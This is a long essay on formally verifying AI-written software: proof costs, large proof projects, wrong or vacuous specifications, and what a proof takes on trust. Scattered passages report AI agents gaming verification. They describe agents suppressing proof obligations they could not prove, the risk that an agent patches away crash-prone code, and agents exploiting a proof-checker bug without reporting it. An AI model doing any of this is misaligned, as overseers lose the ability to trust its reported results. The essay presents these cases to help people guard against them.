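Finding the invariant is usually the hard part. Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) explains that when the solver can't complete a proof, users often have to supply invariants or a reason why a loop ends, and that most developers have never learned the logic this requires. A language model can safely guess invariants, because a false one will fail the first or second obligation.

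### What a failed proof means

A proof can also fail when the code is correct but the invariant is too weak. Suppose the loop's invariant is only that *i* is between 1 and *n* and that *m* is one of the first *i* numbers. This is true, but it allows a state where the list is 9, 4 and the loop has ended with *m* equal to 4. A solver would report that state as a counterexample to the third obligation, even though the program could never reach it, because it would have kept the 9.

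When a proof attempt fails, either the program has a bug or the proof needs a better invariant. If the solver reports an input, people can often find out which without reading the code, by running the program on that input. A wrong answer confirms the bug. If the answer is right, that suggests the proof needs a better invariant, though the program may still fail on another input. If the solver runs out of time, there is no input to try. A proof that the program breaks the rule is much more informative than a failed attempt, because a checker can confirm that proof too.

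Failed proof attempts are still a good way to find bugs. Boris Cherny, who leads the coding agent Claude Code at Anthropic, had a Claude model describe one of the company's software kits in formal languages, mostly Lean. A couple of short prompts produced 16 pull requests that fixed bugs. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) calls this good news but says such a run doesn't yet show whether the code is correct. The proofs apply to the model's formal description of the code, and only to the properties the model selected.

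### Crashes, results and secrets

A program can be "proved" in at least three different senses. The weakest proof shows only that the program never crashes or touches memory it shouldn't. A version of the loop function that always returned *a*[0] would pass, although it would usually give the wrong answer. This proof is still useful, because attackers often take over programs through memory errors. It also requires very little human input, since "never crashes" means much the same for every program.

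A proof of correct function needs a contract specifying how the output must relate to the input, like the one for the largest number. Somebody has to write that contract, and for a compression library or a payment ledger it will be much longer than two lines.

The third kind of proof covers the security of a whole protocol, the procedure that two or more programs follow when they communicate. It has to allow for an attacker who can read, delay and alter the messages between them. Two phones can each do what their specifications require and still leak a conversation if the protocol has a flaw. Developers of messaging apps try to provide *forward secrecy*, which means that someone who steals a phone's keys today can't decrypt last month's messages, and *post-compromise security*, which means that a conversation becomes secure again some time after a theft. Proofs of these properties nearly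 always assume that certain mathematical problems are too hard for the attacker to solve.

Only the third kind covers the attacker's chances of learning a secret, but it isn't always the most useful. For the photo filter, a proof that it never crashes or overwrites other data would rule out most of the serious failures, and the filter has no protocol to prove anything about.

### How the cost fell

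Researchers spent 20 person-years proving seL4 correct, about ten times what it took to build, as Lim, Tu and colleagues note in *Pre-QED* (2026). The proof had about 23 lines for every line of code. CompCert, a compiler with a proof that it translates programs correctly, needed about eight.

Language models began to change this in 2025. The vericoding benchmark, published that September, tested whether they could write both a program and its proof from a formal specification. Off-the-shelf models succeeded on 82 per cent of the tasks in Dafny, 44 per cent in Verus, a verification tool for the language Rust, and 27 per cent in Lean. Dafny's solver does much of the proving by itself, which probably explains part of the gap. Most of the tasks were small. *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, by an engineer at the research company Galois, reports that on larger proofs Claude Code could complete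 many complex steps alone but still needed an expert as "project manager".

AI now saves substantial time on larger proofs. Lean's slides from June 2026 describe an AI-assisted proof about a safety check in the programming language Move. The proof took 27 working days, compared with an estimated five to six months without AI. Category's *finding bugs that frontier models miss* describes a proof that every transaction a blockchain accepts can pay its fees. That proof took four person-weeks to write by hand in July 2025, and Category wouldn't be surprised if agents could now do more than 95 per cent of it. Both comparisons rely on guesses about how long the Move proof would have taken without AI and how much of the blockchain proof agents could now do. People who have just finished a job with AI may overestimate how long it would have taken otherwise.

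*Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) offers a closer comparison with seL4. It describes a proof about xv6, a small operating system core written for teaching, which took 102 days from the first idea to the final theorem. Claude Code helped write the proofs, and the work exposed 11 bugs in xv6, some of which would crash it. The researchers planned the proof in substantial detail and were heavily involved in designing its intermediate steps. Their instructions to the agents were about three times as long as the paper. The two systems and theorems differ too much for an exact ratio, but a job that once took a team years now takes months. The xv6 proof also covers the compiled system, byte by byte, whereas seL4's first proof covered its source code.

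### 123 libraries that don't crash

Google's OSS-Fuzz service continuously fuzzes open-source libraries. Each library needs at least one *harness*, a small program that passes generated data to the library and waits for a crash. In October 2026, Anthropic and Theorem, a formal verification company, announced that they had turned 239 of these harnesses, from 123 libraries, into theorems.

Lim and colleagues describe compiling each library and its harness into one program for RISC-V, a family of processors with an openly published design. Extra checks make the program crash on an invalid memory access instead of continuing with corrupted data. A tool combines the program with formal models of the processor and of Linux, and generates the theorem. Claude then writes a proof in Rocq, and Rocq checks it.

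The theorem is that for every input smaller than 64 MB, the program exits normally, without a memory error or a failed internal check, however the modelled operating system responds. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so fuzzing could never try them all. The researchers can raise the limit, but Claude then has to repeat the proof.

When Claude finds a real bug, it patches the library and proves the theorem for the new version. An agent that can patch the library could game the check by removing any code that might crash, so the researchers penalise patches, give extra credit for proving which inputs a patch affects, and log and audit every patch.

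Published counts of the proofs' total length differ widely. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) gives 180 million lines, whereas Keles writes of a billion. The smaller figure fits the other evidence. Lim and colleagues put a typical proof at about 600,000 lines, so 239 proofs would come to about 143 million. A Russian news report, *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (OpenNET, 2026), also gives 180 million, and says that 600,000 lines cover a program of about 18,000 machine instructions, or about 33 lines of proof per instruction. Lim and colleagues list the computing cost of generating proofs among the things to reduce.

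The project found hundreds of bugs. One was a memory error in libexpat, a widely used library for reading structured documents, and others appeared only with inputs of tens of megabytes, which fuzzers rarely reach. According to Anthropic, some of the bugs had gone undetected for years. Because the proofs used the fuzzers' own harnesses and looked for the same kinds of crash, this is good evidence that long fuzzing campaigns miss bugs. It doesn't show which method would find more bugs in a new program, because these programs had already been fuzzed and developers had presumably fixed much of what the fuzzers found.

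Two other proofs cover more than crashes. OpenNET reports that Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of the compression library zlib conforms to its published standard. Claude also wrote an interpreter for part of the programming language Python, with a proof that it follows a formal description of how Python behaves. The researchers then compared this interpreter with the standard one on more than 1.7 million random programs. The two agreed on 99.95 per cent of them, and the 850 or so disagreements were known edge cases. The comparison was worth making because a proof can't show whether the formal description matches the Python people use.

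### One path through the library

The theorems cover single-threaded programs, which run one sequence of instructions at a time, with all their code in one file. They don't cover faults in real hardware. Lim and colleagues think a more serious limit is that a harness usually calls the library in only one way.

They illustrate this with a small example library for reading data in pieces. Its harness opens some data, reads once and closes it, and a proof that this never crashes would succeed. But the library limits each read to the total length of the data instead of the length that remains. If a program opens 64 bytes and reads 40 bytes twice, the second read goes 16 bytes past the end. The theorem doesn't cover repeated reads, even though the library is designed for them.

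Lim and colleagues examined 29 of the libraries and found that the harnesses used, on average, 22.1 per cent of the functions that each library offers to other programs. The share was 58 per cent for zlib and 0.7 per cent for Varnish, which speeds up websites. Even these figures may overstate coverage, because a function counts as covered if the harness calls it once in one way.

The proposed remedy is a harness that turns its input into any legal sequence of calls, such as open, read, read, close. A proof about that harness would hold for every program that uses the library properly. Agents wrote such harnesses for all 29 libraries, and the average coverage rose to 89.3 per cent. Ordinary fuzzing with these harnesses has already exposed new bugs.

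They are harder to prove, and Lim and colleagues have published them as a challenge. The library's state now carries over from one call to the next, so the prover needs an invariant, as it did for the loop. In the example, the invariant would be that the current position never passes the end of the data, a condition the faulty function fails to maintain.

Lim and colleagues left out OpenSSL and another encryption library because each offers more than 2,000 functions, and a harness for all of them would be too long for people to review properly. This is a problem for the idea that people can read the specification instead of the code, since the specifications for some of the most important libraries may be nearly unreadable too.

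### Signal, down to the machine instructions

Researchers had been proving things about the messaging service Signal for years before AI agents could help much. In *An Analysis of Signal's PQXDH*, Bhargavan, Jacomme and colleagues (2023) examined the procedure two phones use to agree on their first shared key, after Signal had redesigned the procedure to resist future quantum computers. They found some issues and worked with Signal's developers to improve the design. In *Helping Secure Signal's Post-Quantum Transition*, Bhargavan (2025) described similar work on the procedure that keeps changing the keys during a conversation, and this time the work also covered the implementation.

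In November 2026 Google DeepMind extended such proofs to the compiled program. According to Schock's *AlphaProof Code* (2026), human experts decided what to prove, and a system of AI agents of the same name wrote the proofs in Lean. The work took four weeks, and Google DeepMind says such tasks used to take expert teams years.

The published line counts differ here too. A summary of Kohli and Chaudhuri's announcement, *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (2026), gives "over three million", and Schock gives over six million. The research paper's count is about 6.5 million, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026).

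A more useful number is the 26,000 lines that people have to trust, which set out the security properties and the processor's behaviour. At 400 lines an hour, somebody could read those in 65 hours, whereas the proofs would take about eight working years. Even so, 26,000 lines is about three times the length of seL4's entire source code, though other projects can reuse the part that describes the processor.

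The agents also flagged about 1 per cent of the codebase for closer human review. This saved reviewers a great deal of reading, but they depended on the agents to choose which code they read.

The proofs cover confidentiality, authenticity, forward secrecy and post-compromise security in conversations between two people. Some use a *computational* model, which assumes that the attacker has limited computing power and that the encryption is as strong as its designers assume. These cover attackers with today's computers. For a future attacker with a quantum computer, the proofs show only that the initial agreement on a key stays secret. They use a *symbolic* model, which assumes that nobody can decrypt a message without the key. This makes proofs easier, but it leaves out attacks that exploit weaknesses in the encryption itself.

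The theorems are about a small command-line program built on Signal's code library. They don't cover the whole library, the app on people's phones, or key generation. If a phone generated predictable keys, an attacker could read the messages even though all the theorems were true.

As a check on the method, the researchers put two old bugs back into test versions of the program. In both cases the agents proved that the altered program violated one of the symbolic security theorems. Two known bugs are too small a sample to show much about how many unknown ones the method would catch, but the results do show that the theorem is strong enough to rule out some insecure programs.

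### Why compiled code matters for unreadable programs

A proof about source code doesn't directly cover the machine instructions that the computer runs, because the compiler may introduce errors. One option is to use a formally verified compiler, such as CompCert. Another is to prove properties of the compiled program directly, as Anthropic and Google DeepMind did.

Direct proof suits unreadable code particularly well because it doesn't depend on how the source looks or whether any exists. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, points out that the method works for any compiler and language, and even for handwritten machine instructions. If agents stop using human-readable programming languages, as some engineers expect, this kind of proof would still work. It would also close the gap between a program and its formal description, which worries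 Tolmach and Klaus, because the theorem is about the file that runs.

However, the proofs for the 123 libraries cover the RISC-V files, while most servers and desktop computers use x86 processors. A different compiler produces the x86 files and could introduce its own mistakes. Leip's project is trying to extend the method to x86, which is harder to describe formally. In October the project published what it believes is the first proof to cover a complete x86 program of this kind running on Linux.

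Unreadable code may also be harder to prove things about. Lim and colleagues expect that larger proofs will need to recover some of the source code's structure, which is hard to see in the detail of machine instructions. If the source code had no clear structure, the prover would have less to recover. An agent that has to supply a proof therefore has some reason to write orderly code, even if no person will read it.

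### Do verified parts make a verified whole?

De Moura argues that verified parts combine into a verified whole. Testing doesn't work this way, because joining two tested parts creates situations that neither set of tests included. If he is right, people could trust an unreadable million-line program by proving a few hundred lines correct at a time.

Contracts make this possible. Suppose a game's scoreboard uses the loop function to find the day's best score. A proof about the scoreboard doesn't depend on the code inside the loop. It has to show that the list contains at least one score whenever the scoreboard calls the function, and it can then assume that the function returns the highest. The list is empty on a day when nobody plays, so the proof fails and exposes the problem before the game is released. If an agent later replaced the loop with code no person could follow, a proof about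 the scoreboard would still hold if the new code met the same contract.

The xv6 proof is good evidence that this works on a real system. It ends in one theorem about the entire operating system core and another about a small program running on top of it. But every layer of the proof uses the same framework, so the checker could confirm that each layer provided what the next one needed.

The usual objection is that parts combine only if their assumptions match, and people often verify them separately. The example library from Lim and colleagues has a valid proof, but the proof assumes that callers read once. A developer who sees the word "verified" might write a program that reads twice, which breaks that assumption. Anyone who tried to prove the developer's program correct would discover that no theorem covers two reads, but if nobody tries, the developer gets no warning.

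Sometimes people verify the parts of a system and leave the connections between them for later. SP1 is a virtual processor that produces evidence that it ran a program correctly, and its designers divided it into units called chips. The Ethereum Foundation reviewed a Lean proof about SP1 and found that the proof assumes, without proving, that the mechanism which "binds together statements proven in different 'chips'" is correct. This assumption was openly listed, but a fault in that mechanism could make the whole processor wrong even if every theorem about a chip were true.

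Two programs with matching contracts may also interpret the same number differently. A payroll program might send amounts in whole dollars to a ledger that expects cents. If the ledger's contract requires only a non-negative whole number, the payroll program satisfies it, and everyone receives a hundredth of their salary. The ledger's developers could prevent this by including the unit in the contract, but only if they anticipated the problem.

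Some properties can hold for each part of a system but fail for the whole, even when every contract is right. Suppose two parts of a bank's system run at the same time. One locks the accounts and then the transaction log, so that nothing else can change them while it works, and the other locks the log and then the accounts. Each finishes correctly when it runs alone. If both take their first lock at the same moment, each will wait forever for the lock the other holds. Ruling this out requires a proof about the whole system, such as that every part takes the locks in the same order. The theorems about the 123 libraries don't rule it out, because they cover only programs that do one thing at a time.

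## Does the specification say what people want?

Suppose an agent writes a sorting routine and proves that its output is always in ascending order. The same could be proved of a program that ignores its input and returns an empty list, because nothing in an empty list is out of order. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) gives this example of a specification that leaves out half of what people mean by sorting, namely that the output must contain the same items as the input.

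"The same items" has to be defined carefully too. If it means only that every item in each list appears in the other, a program could turn 3, 1, 3 into 1, 3, and a shop that sorted its payments this way would lose one. The specification must require each item to appear the same number of times in both lists. A list of plain numbers then has only one correct answer. A list of orders sorted by price may still have several, because either of two orders at the same price can come first. A user who had already sorted the orders by date might expect those at the same price to stay in date order.

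A specification can also go wrong by assuming something impossible. Tolmach and Klaus describe a test in which a language model had to formally state the deliberately false claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. The right answer is 45, because 3ˣ⁺² is nine times 3ˣ. The model declared *x* to be a natural number (0, 1, 2 and so on). No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the claim covered no cases, which made the false statement provable.

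Logicians call such a claim *vacuous*. According to *Bounded Loops* (2026), commercial model checkers look for vacuous results as a standard step. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes one such check, which replaces the conclusion with an arbitrary one and tests whether the proof still works. If it does, the assumptions probably contradict each other. The empty list is harder to catch, because "ascending order" is a sensible requirement that covers only part of what people wanted.

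### 49,280 obligations and two broken programs

*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes a collection of security software that coding agents wrote and verified in SPARK, a version of the programming language Ada designed for proof. It includes encryption routines, the protocols behind private networks and secure websites, and a messaging client. The collection has about 78,000 lines of code, and the tools proved all 49,280 of its proof obligations. A person had written one component, which accounts for 5,039 of those obligations. Philipp, who works at the German security company secunet, set the direction, reviewed the specifications and caught agents suppressing obligations they couldn't prove, but wrote none of the code or proofs in the agents' components.

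The proofs vary in strength. For some routines with fairly simple mathematics, such as the AES cipher, they show that the program computes the right result. For the protocols and the encryption schemes designed to resist quantum computers, they generally show only that the program is free of run-time errors, such as reading outside the bounds of a list.

Philipp estimates, based on one scheme, FrodoKEM, that this took 20 to 40 times less human effort than comparable verification by hand. A junior developer had needed about six weeks, or 240 hours, for a similar program and proof, while the agents needed about six hours of supervision, a factor of 40. Including the time spent on reviews and on improving the agents' instructions lowers the factor to about 20. Philipp calls the comparison illustrative only, and an experienced developer might have narrowed the gap considerably.

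FrodoKEM also contained one of the two defects that passed every proof. The scheme packs the bits of a message into a list of numbers, and how many bits go into each number depends on the scheme's size. The agent's encoder always packed two, which is right only for the smallest size. The program passed the official tests for that size, which list inputs with their correct outputs, but the tests for the larger sizes exposed the mistake.

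The other defect was in SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote computers. Both computers calculate their encryption keys by joining four values in a fixed order and scrambling the result. The agent's code swapped the second and third values. The opening handshake still worked, because it doesn't use those keys, but the first encrypted message failed when the program connected to OpenSSH, an independent implementation. If Philipp had tested the program only against another copy of itself, both copies would have made the same swap and communicated without error.

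The proofs for both programs covered only run-time errors. Philipp presents the FrodoKEM case as a correct proof of a wrong specification, but it is more accurate to say that nobody had formally specified the right answer. A full specification could have caught both defects if its author had read the standards correctly. An agent that misreads a standard when writing the code may well misread it again when writing the specification. Both checks that worked used correct answers from outside the project.

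### What a 99 per cent success rate measured

*Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three ways an AI-written proof can fail to prove something worth knowing. The verifier may reject the proof. It may accept a proof whose contract has no link to the program's specification. Or the link may exist, but the specification may not express what the user asked for.

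To study the second failure, they reproduced an earlier method in which a model writes a program in Dafny for translation into Python. Claude Opus 4.7 made ten attempts at each of 164 small programming problems, and Dafny accepted 99.1 per cent of the results. But only 5.3 per cent of the accepted programs had any postcondition, and only 1.9 per cent had one referring to a separately defined specification. For the other 94.7 per cent, Dafny had proved properties such as termination, but no general statement about the answer.

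The example in the prompt had no postcondition either, which probably explains much of this. The study shows that a 99 per cent acceptance rate from Dafny can include programs whose answers nobody has proved anything about. It doesn't show that 98 per cent of the proofs were vacuous, because the 1.9 per cent figure excludes any postcondition that doesn't refer to a separate specification. A postcondition such as "the result is twice the input" is meaningful but still counts as a failure.

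For the third failure, Vempaty and colleagues used their own system, VCG, which rejects any program whose contract isn't linked to its specification. On two sets of Rust problems, 11.5 per cent (124 of 1,080) and 14.8 per cent (229 of 1,545) of the fully verified programs still failed hidden tests. Wrong specifications could explain these failures, but so could faults in the translation to Rust or in the tests. More direct evidence comes from the other 1,316 verified programs in the second set, which passed the hidden tests. When Vempaty and colleagues checked the specifications of these programs, only 40.7 per cent passed.

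A wrong specification can even make the program worse. Emergence AI's *VCG* describes a system that the company built. On Python problems, the system's programs passed the tests 14 to 16 percentage points less often than programs the same model wrote from a single prompt with no proof. Emergence AI blames this mainly on specifications that drifted from the request, since the system then has to write code that fits the mistake. It also suspects that the model had seen some of the problems in training, which would help it more when it answered directly.

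### When AI writes the specification too

People who defend unread code often say that a specification is easier to write than a program. The reverse may be true for language models. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026) found that models that could write a correct program for a programming-contest problem often failed to write a faithful specification for it. Another model acting as judge missed 26 per cent of the failures that tests caught.

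A model may also describe a system from its training data instead of the one it was asked to describe. Tolmach and Klaus cite a case in which researchers asked Claude for a formal description of Etcd, a database that uses a published procedure called Raft to keep its copies in agreement. Claude returned essentially the description in the appendix of the original Raft paper. This description passed every check, even though it had little to do with Etcd.

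Omissions are harder to spot. Farchi (2026), in *Trust the Spec, Not the Code*, had ChatGPT write a small simulated bank from a specification in ordinary language and light mathematics, and then put the specification into formal notation. The formal version named the paying user and the account to charge but left out the rule that the user must own the account, so it would have allowed Bob to pay with Ann's money. A proof that transfers never change the total amount of money didn't reveal the problem, because the total is the same whoever pays. Farchi found it by reading the formal version.

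Sometimes the request contradicts itself. Shashank (2026), in *FCP*, gives the example of a shop that wants a function to calculate what customers pay. Shipping is free on orders of $50 or more, and adding an item must never lower the total. But an order of $49.99 costs $54.98 with shipping, and an order of $50 costs $50, so the two rules can't both hold. Three language models identified the conflict and resolved it in three different ways. Each model wrote between 134 and 745 tests, and its program passed them all but broke one of the shop's rules. Reading the code wouldn't have resolved the conflict either, because only the shop can decide which rule takes priority.

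Shashank proposes having two models separately translate the request into formal terms, then looking for cases where they disagree. In a study of four hardware designs, only 45 per cent of the models' 98 formal versions meant the same as the reference version. The two models disagreed on 45 requirements, and every disagreement involved a real error. In a study of ten programming tasks, accepting any program that passed its own tests would have approved all 33 violations of the requests, while Shashank's method approved three. All three came from one ambiguous phrase that both formal versions and all three programs had interpreted the same way. Agreement between models is therefore useful evidence, but not proof, that they understood the request.

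### Ways to catch a wrong specification

The simplest remedy is to ask people what they want before writing code. Shashank's method produces three questions for the shop's owner: which rule takes precedence at the threshold, which amount the $50 refers to, and how to round half a cent. The owner can answer them without knowing formal logic.

Hickey (2026), in *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon*, turns this into a routine. A person writes the objective in prose, and AI agents search it for contradictions and gaps. They then interview the person and record the answers. The result is a set of requirements, still in prose, with the conditions for success fixed before work starts. Hickey puts the specification first because one written after the code is only "a description". An agent that writes the specification last can just record what its program does. Farchi recommends the same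 order but admits writing the formal version of the bank's rules after the code.

Hickey's agents also have to supply *certificates*, which restate in simpler terms what the agents have proved. The proof checker confirms that the original theorem implies the restatement, so the restatement can be weaker than the theorem but never stronger. A certificate can be as simple as an ordinary test, such as "the input 3, 1, 2 gives 1, 2, 3", with a proof that it holds. Someone who understands the certificate can rely on it without understanding the theorem, but still has to notice anything it leaves out. Hickey used the method to direct agents that built a compiler, other software and a processor design in five weeks. The demonstration is impressive, but Hickey is a specialist in formal methods and didn't measure how well other people understood the certificates.

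Amster and colleagues instead have one model read only the formal specification and describe in plain English what it guarantees. A second model compares that description with the original request. The first model never sees the request, because a model that has just read "sort a list" tends to describe the specification as requiring sorting, whether or not it does. They tested this on 3,234 pairs of requests and formal statements in four languages. Averaged over faithful and faulty statements, the method was right 88 to 93 per cent of the time, compared with 80 to 84 per cent for a single model that saw both texts.

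These results are encouraging, but roughly one judgement in ten is still wrong. In Lean, the method missed more of the faulty statements than a single model with better instructions did. When the second model also saw the formal text, the advantage almost disappeared with the strongest model Amster and colleagues tried. A faithful translation can also hide a contradiction. *Beyond LLM Judge* reports a case where a model judged the English version of a mathematical statement faithful, although the statement's assumptions contradicted each other. That case led to the check for vacuous proofs.

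Testers can test a specification much as they test a program. They give it an input with a correct output, which it must accept, and then the same input with a wrong output, which it must reject. A sorting specification that requires only "ascending order" fails this test because it accepts an empty list as the output for 3, 1, 2.

*VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) ran such tests on 7,081 AI-written programs that the Rust verifier Verus had accepted, and 23.6 per cent of the programs had contracts that failed. One function was supposed to return the shortest list in a collection, but its contract required only that the result be as short as the shortest list. Given the lists [1, 2] and [3], the contract would have allowed the answer [9], which isn't in the collection. The models were well behind today's best, so the failure rate may have fallen since.

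To measure how much these tests miss, Wang and colleagues took 395 good contracts and changed them in known ways to make 943 variants. The tests caught 82 per cent of the variants. They caught none of the 72 that required too much of the output, because the programs happened to meet the extra requirements. Such a mistake does little harm until somebody wants to replace the program with another correct one.

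Tools can also look for gaps in a specification by examining the code. *Static coverage in deductive software verification* describes a method that flags parts of a program that no specification constrains. If the code in Farchi's bank example checked who owned each account but its contract mentioned only the total, such a tool could flag the ownership check. Somebody would then have to work out what the flagged code was for. If the code were unreadable, they might learn that a rule was missing but not which one.

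Philipp suggests that standards bodies publish formal specifications alongside their prose. The swapped values in SSH would then have made a proof fail. This seems the best remedy where a standard exists, because every company that implements SSH could use the same specification and report mistakes in it. It can't help a company whose program must follow rules nobody else uses.

### Usability, fairness and the physical world

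Some requirements are hard to state formally. Philipp's agents also built a graphical interface for the messaging client, with proofs that parts of it are free of run-time errors, but no proof obligation could express whether it was smooth or pleasant to look at. Keles made the same point about user interfaces in general. Developers can judge these qualities by watching people use the program, even if nobody can read its code.

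People can write exact definitions of fairness but disagree about which to use. Suppose a program decides on loans for two groups of 100 applicants, and 60 people in the first group would repay but only 40 in the second. A program that approved exactly those people would make no mistakes, but it would approve 60 per cent of one group and 40 per cent of the other. A program that approved the same share of both groups would have to refuse some people who would repay or approve some who wouldn't. Some people would call the first program fair, and others the second. A proof can show which definition a program meets, but the bank or lawmakers have to choose the definition.

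People may also not know enough about the physical world to write the specification. Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, describes four levels: the properties people care about, the specification, the program and reality. A proof that a program meets its specification closes only one of the three gaps between these levels. His example is a proposal to require machines that make DNA to prove that each piece is safe for humans. Biologists don't know what all of human DNA does, and he said the proposal would require "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". If safety were proved in a mathematical model of the body, someone would still have to show that the model matches real bodies.

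Hatfield-Dodds maintains a widely used tool for property-based testing, and he was mainly criticising proposals to prove that AI systems themselves are safe. He broadly favours using AI to write verified software and wants proof to be one method among several. People can also choose to prove a more modest property. For example, a DNA machine could come with a proof that it never makes any sequence on a list of known dangerous ones. That would be worth having, although biologists would have to write the list and keep adding to it.

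*So You Want to Build a Mainstream Formally Verifiable Language* (Fedorin, 2026) draws a similar conclusion for most software. Whether a specification suits its purpose usually depends on something outside the computer, so a better programming language can't settle the question.

The loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket in June 1996 shows what can happen when software is reused in conditions its requirements don't cover. The rocket's navigation software came from Ariane 4. One instruction converted a number related to horizontal speed into a 16-bit format, which can't hold anything above 32,767. Engineers had left that conversion unprotected because the number could never get that large on Ariane 4. Ariane 5 picked up horizontal speed much faster, and the conversion failed about 37 seconds into the flight. The main and backup navigation units both shut down, as their specification required after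 any such error, and the rocket swerved off course and broke up. The official inquiry found that the software's requirements didn't include Ariane 5's flight path.

A proof could have helped here. To prove that the conversion never fails, engineers would have had to write down the largest value it could receive, which would have made the assumption visible. The proof would have failed, months before the launch, if they had used Ariane 5's figures. But it would have succeeded with Ariane 4's, so someone would still have had to realise that the value needed updating for the new rocket.

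### When a specification is as hard to read as the code

Defenders of unread code can accept all this and still say that people should spend their time on the specification because it is much shorter than the code, and they are clearly right in the case of sorting.

Farchi offers the bank as another example. When it gained scheduled transfers, the code grew from 106 lines to 265, but the main rule, that transfers never change the total amount of money, stayed the same. The rule stayed short because it doesn't cover scheduling. A bank that accepted scheduled transfers and never carried them out would also keep the total constant. To rule that out, the specification has to define when each transfer happens and what to do if the money isn't there, so it grows along with the program. Farchi also never proved that the code met the specification, and relied on the AI for that step.

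A specification tends to stay short when a simple relation connects the input with the right output, as in sorting, or in compressing a file and recovering the original. It grows when the rules have many exceptions, as in payroll, or when a library offers many functions, as OpenSSL does. It also grows when it has to describe the program's surroundings as well as the program, as in the Signal proofs. AI doesn't necessarily make long specifications easier to manage. Once Farchi's specifications grew past a few pages, ChatGPT sometimes silently dropped parts of them.

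Certificates could reduce how much people have to read. The certificates for Hickey's software and chip tools total 1,884 lines, compared with about 20,000 lines of formal text for the systems. But a line of logic usually takes longer to understand than a line of ordinary code, and Hickey concedes that formal statements are hard to read too.

Even a short specification can be wrong in ways that careful people miss, partly because readers are better at judging what is written than at noticing what is missing. *IronSpec*, a set of methods for testing specifications, uncovered ten specification bugs across six real verified systems. Wang and colleagues reviewed 61 suspicious contracts from the 762 they had been using as the standard of correctness and judged that 36 probably had defects.

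Considering the simplest program that meets a specification may help show whether the specification says what people want. If it says only that the output must be in ascending order, a program can meet it by returning an empty list, and if it says only that the total never changes, a program can meet it by never moving any money. An agent can search for such programs, and the people who asked for the software can see at once that they are useless. The same approach could help with payroll, because a clerk who can't read a 50-page formal specification can still check one employee's payslip against the hours worked.

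## What a proof takes on trust

A program can fail even if its specification describes exactly what people want and a valid proof shows that the program meets it. The proof holds in practice only if the proof checker works, the compiler translates the program correctly and the processor behaves as documented. The checker, compiler and processor are part of the *trusted base*, which is everything a proof depends on in practice but does not itself show to be correct.

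### A correct proof about the wrong integers

Binary search finds a number in a sorted list by looking at the middle item, discarding the half that can't contain the number, and repeating. In the textbook *Programming Pearls* (1986), Jon Bentley proved a version correct and then tested it. Bloch (2006), in *Extra, Extra*, reported that Bentley's program had a bug that had gone unnoticed for two decades. Bloch's own version, in Java's standard library, had the same bug for about nine years before it broke someone's program.

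To find the middle, the program adds the lowest and highest positions it still has to search and halves the sum. Suppose the list has 1.5 billion items and the number being searched for is in the upper half. After one step, the lowest position is 750,000,000 and the highest is 1,499,999,999. Their sum, 2,249,999,999, is too large for a signed 32-bit number, so it wraps round to −2,044,967,297, and the program looks for the middle item at a negative position. Java stops with an error, and in C the result is unpredictable.

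The reasoning was correct for ideal integers, which can grow without limit. Nobody in the 1980s expected a list of a billion items, but such lists were common at Google by 2006. The usual repair is to add half the distance between the two positions to the lower one, which avoids the overflow. A verification tool that models 32-bit numbers would have rejected the original line, as CppVerify rejected the absolute-value function. In 2008 a reader pointed out that even Bloch's corrected version for C relied on behaviour that the language standard doesn't guarantee.

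### The checker, the solver and the translation

A fault in the proof checker does the most damage, because a checker that accepts invalid proofs undermines every result that depends on it. Relying on a checker also seems to start an endless regress, since somebody would have to verify the checker, and then whatever verified it. The computer scientist John McCarthy (1989) gave two answers in *The Very Idea of Program Verification*. A checker is a single program that many people use, so a great deal of human work on it is justified. It can also check a proof of its own correctness. McCarthy admitted that this isn't conclusive, but thought a bug was unlikely to take the one form that would make a checker wrongly accept that proof.

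That was reasonable when the people writing proofs were honest. An agent that makes thousands of attempts to get a proof accepted is more likely to come across a rare bug, and it has no reason to report the bug. Keles notes that when people discuss new Lean proofs, they now consider whether a language model has exploited a bug in Lean's core.

Verus, like Dafny, relies on a solver instead of a small checker. If its solver, z3, wrongly reports that a proof obligation can never be false, Verus accepts a false claim. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) reports that researchers have found dozens of solver bugs of this kind, most of them in z3.

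If the tool mistranslates the program into logic, the solver may give a correct answer about a formula that doesn't match the program. Philipp knows of three bugs in one version of Verus that each let an ordinary program pass verification with a false claim.

Even the software that reports the result can be at fault. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) describes a case in a system called IronFleet. IronFleet's developers had packaged the solver with incompatible files, so the solver crashed on starting. The verifier printed a summary that listed no errors, followed by a message that the solver had crashed. The build tool read only the summary, so it would have reported success for any program, including one that asserted something false.

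### The compiler

A proof about source code also relies on the compiler not introducing errors. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) tested compilers with Csmith, a tool they built to generate random C programs that each have only one correct result. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran each compiled version and compared the outputs. Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs in 11 compilers. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others.

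One of the 11 was CompCert, the verified compiler. Its proof did not cover the front end, the part that reads the source program, and Csmith found six cases where the front end caused CompCert to produce wrong code. In one of them, the compiled program treated −1 as greater than a value that can only be 0 or 1. Two more bugs came from the formal description of the PowerPC processor, which left out a limit on the size of a number in one instruction. The next tool in the chain caught both.

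All these faults lay outside what the proof had established. Yang and colleagues used about six years of processor time to search for bugs in the middle of the compiler, where the proof applied, and found none. The other compilers had many bugs in that part. CompCert's developer responded by extending the proof to part of the front end.

### The code around the proof

Verified programs usually need some unverified code to read files, send messages and so on. If that code breaks an assumption of the proof, the verified part can produce wrong results even if it contains no mistakes.

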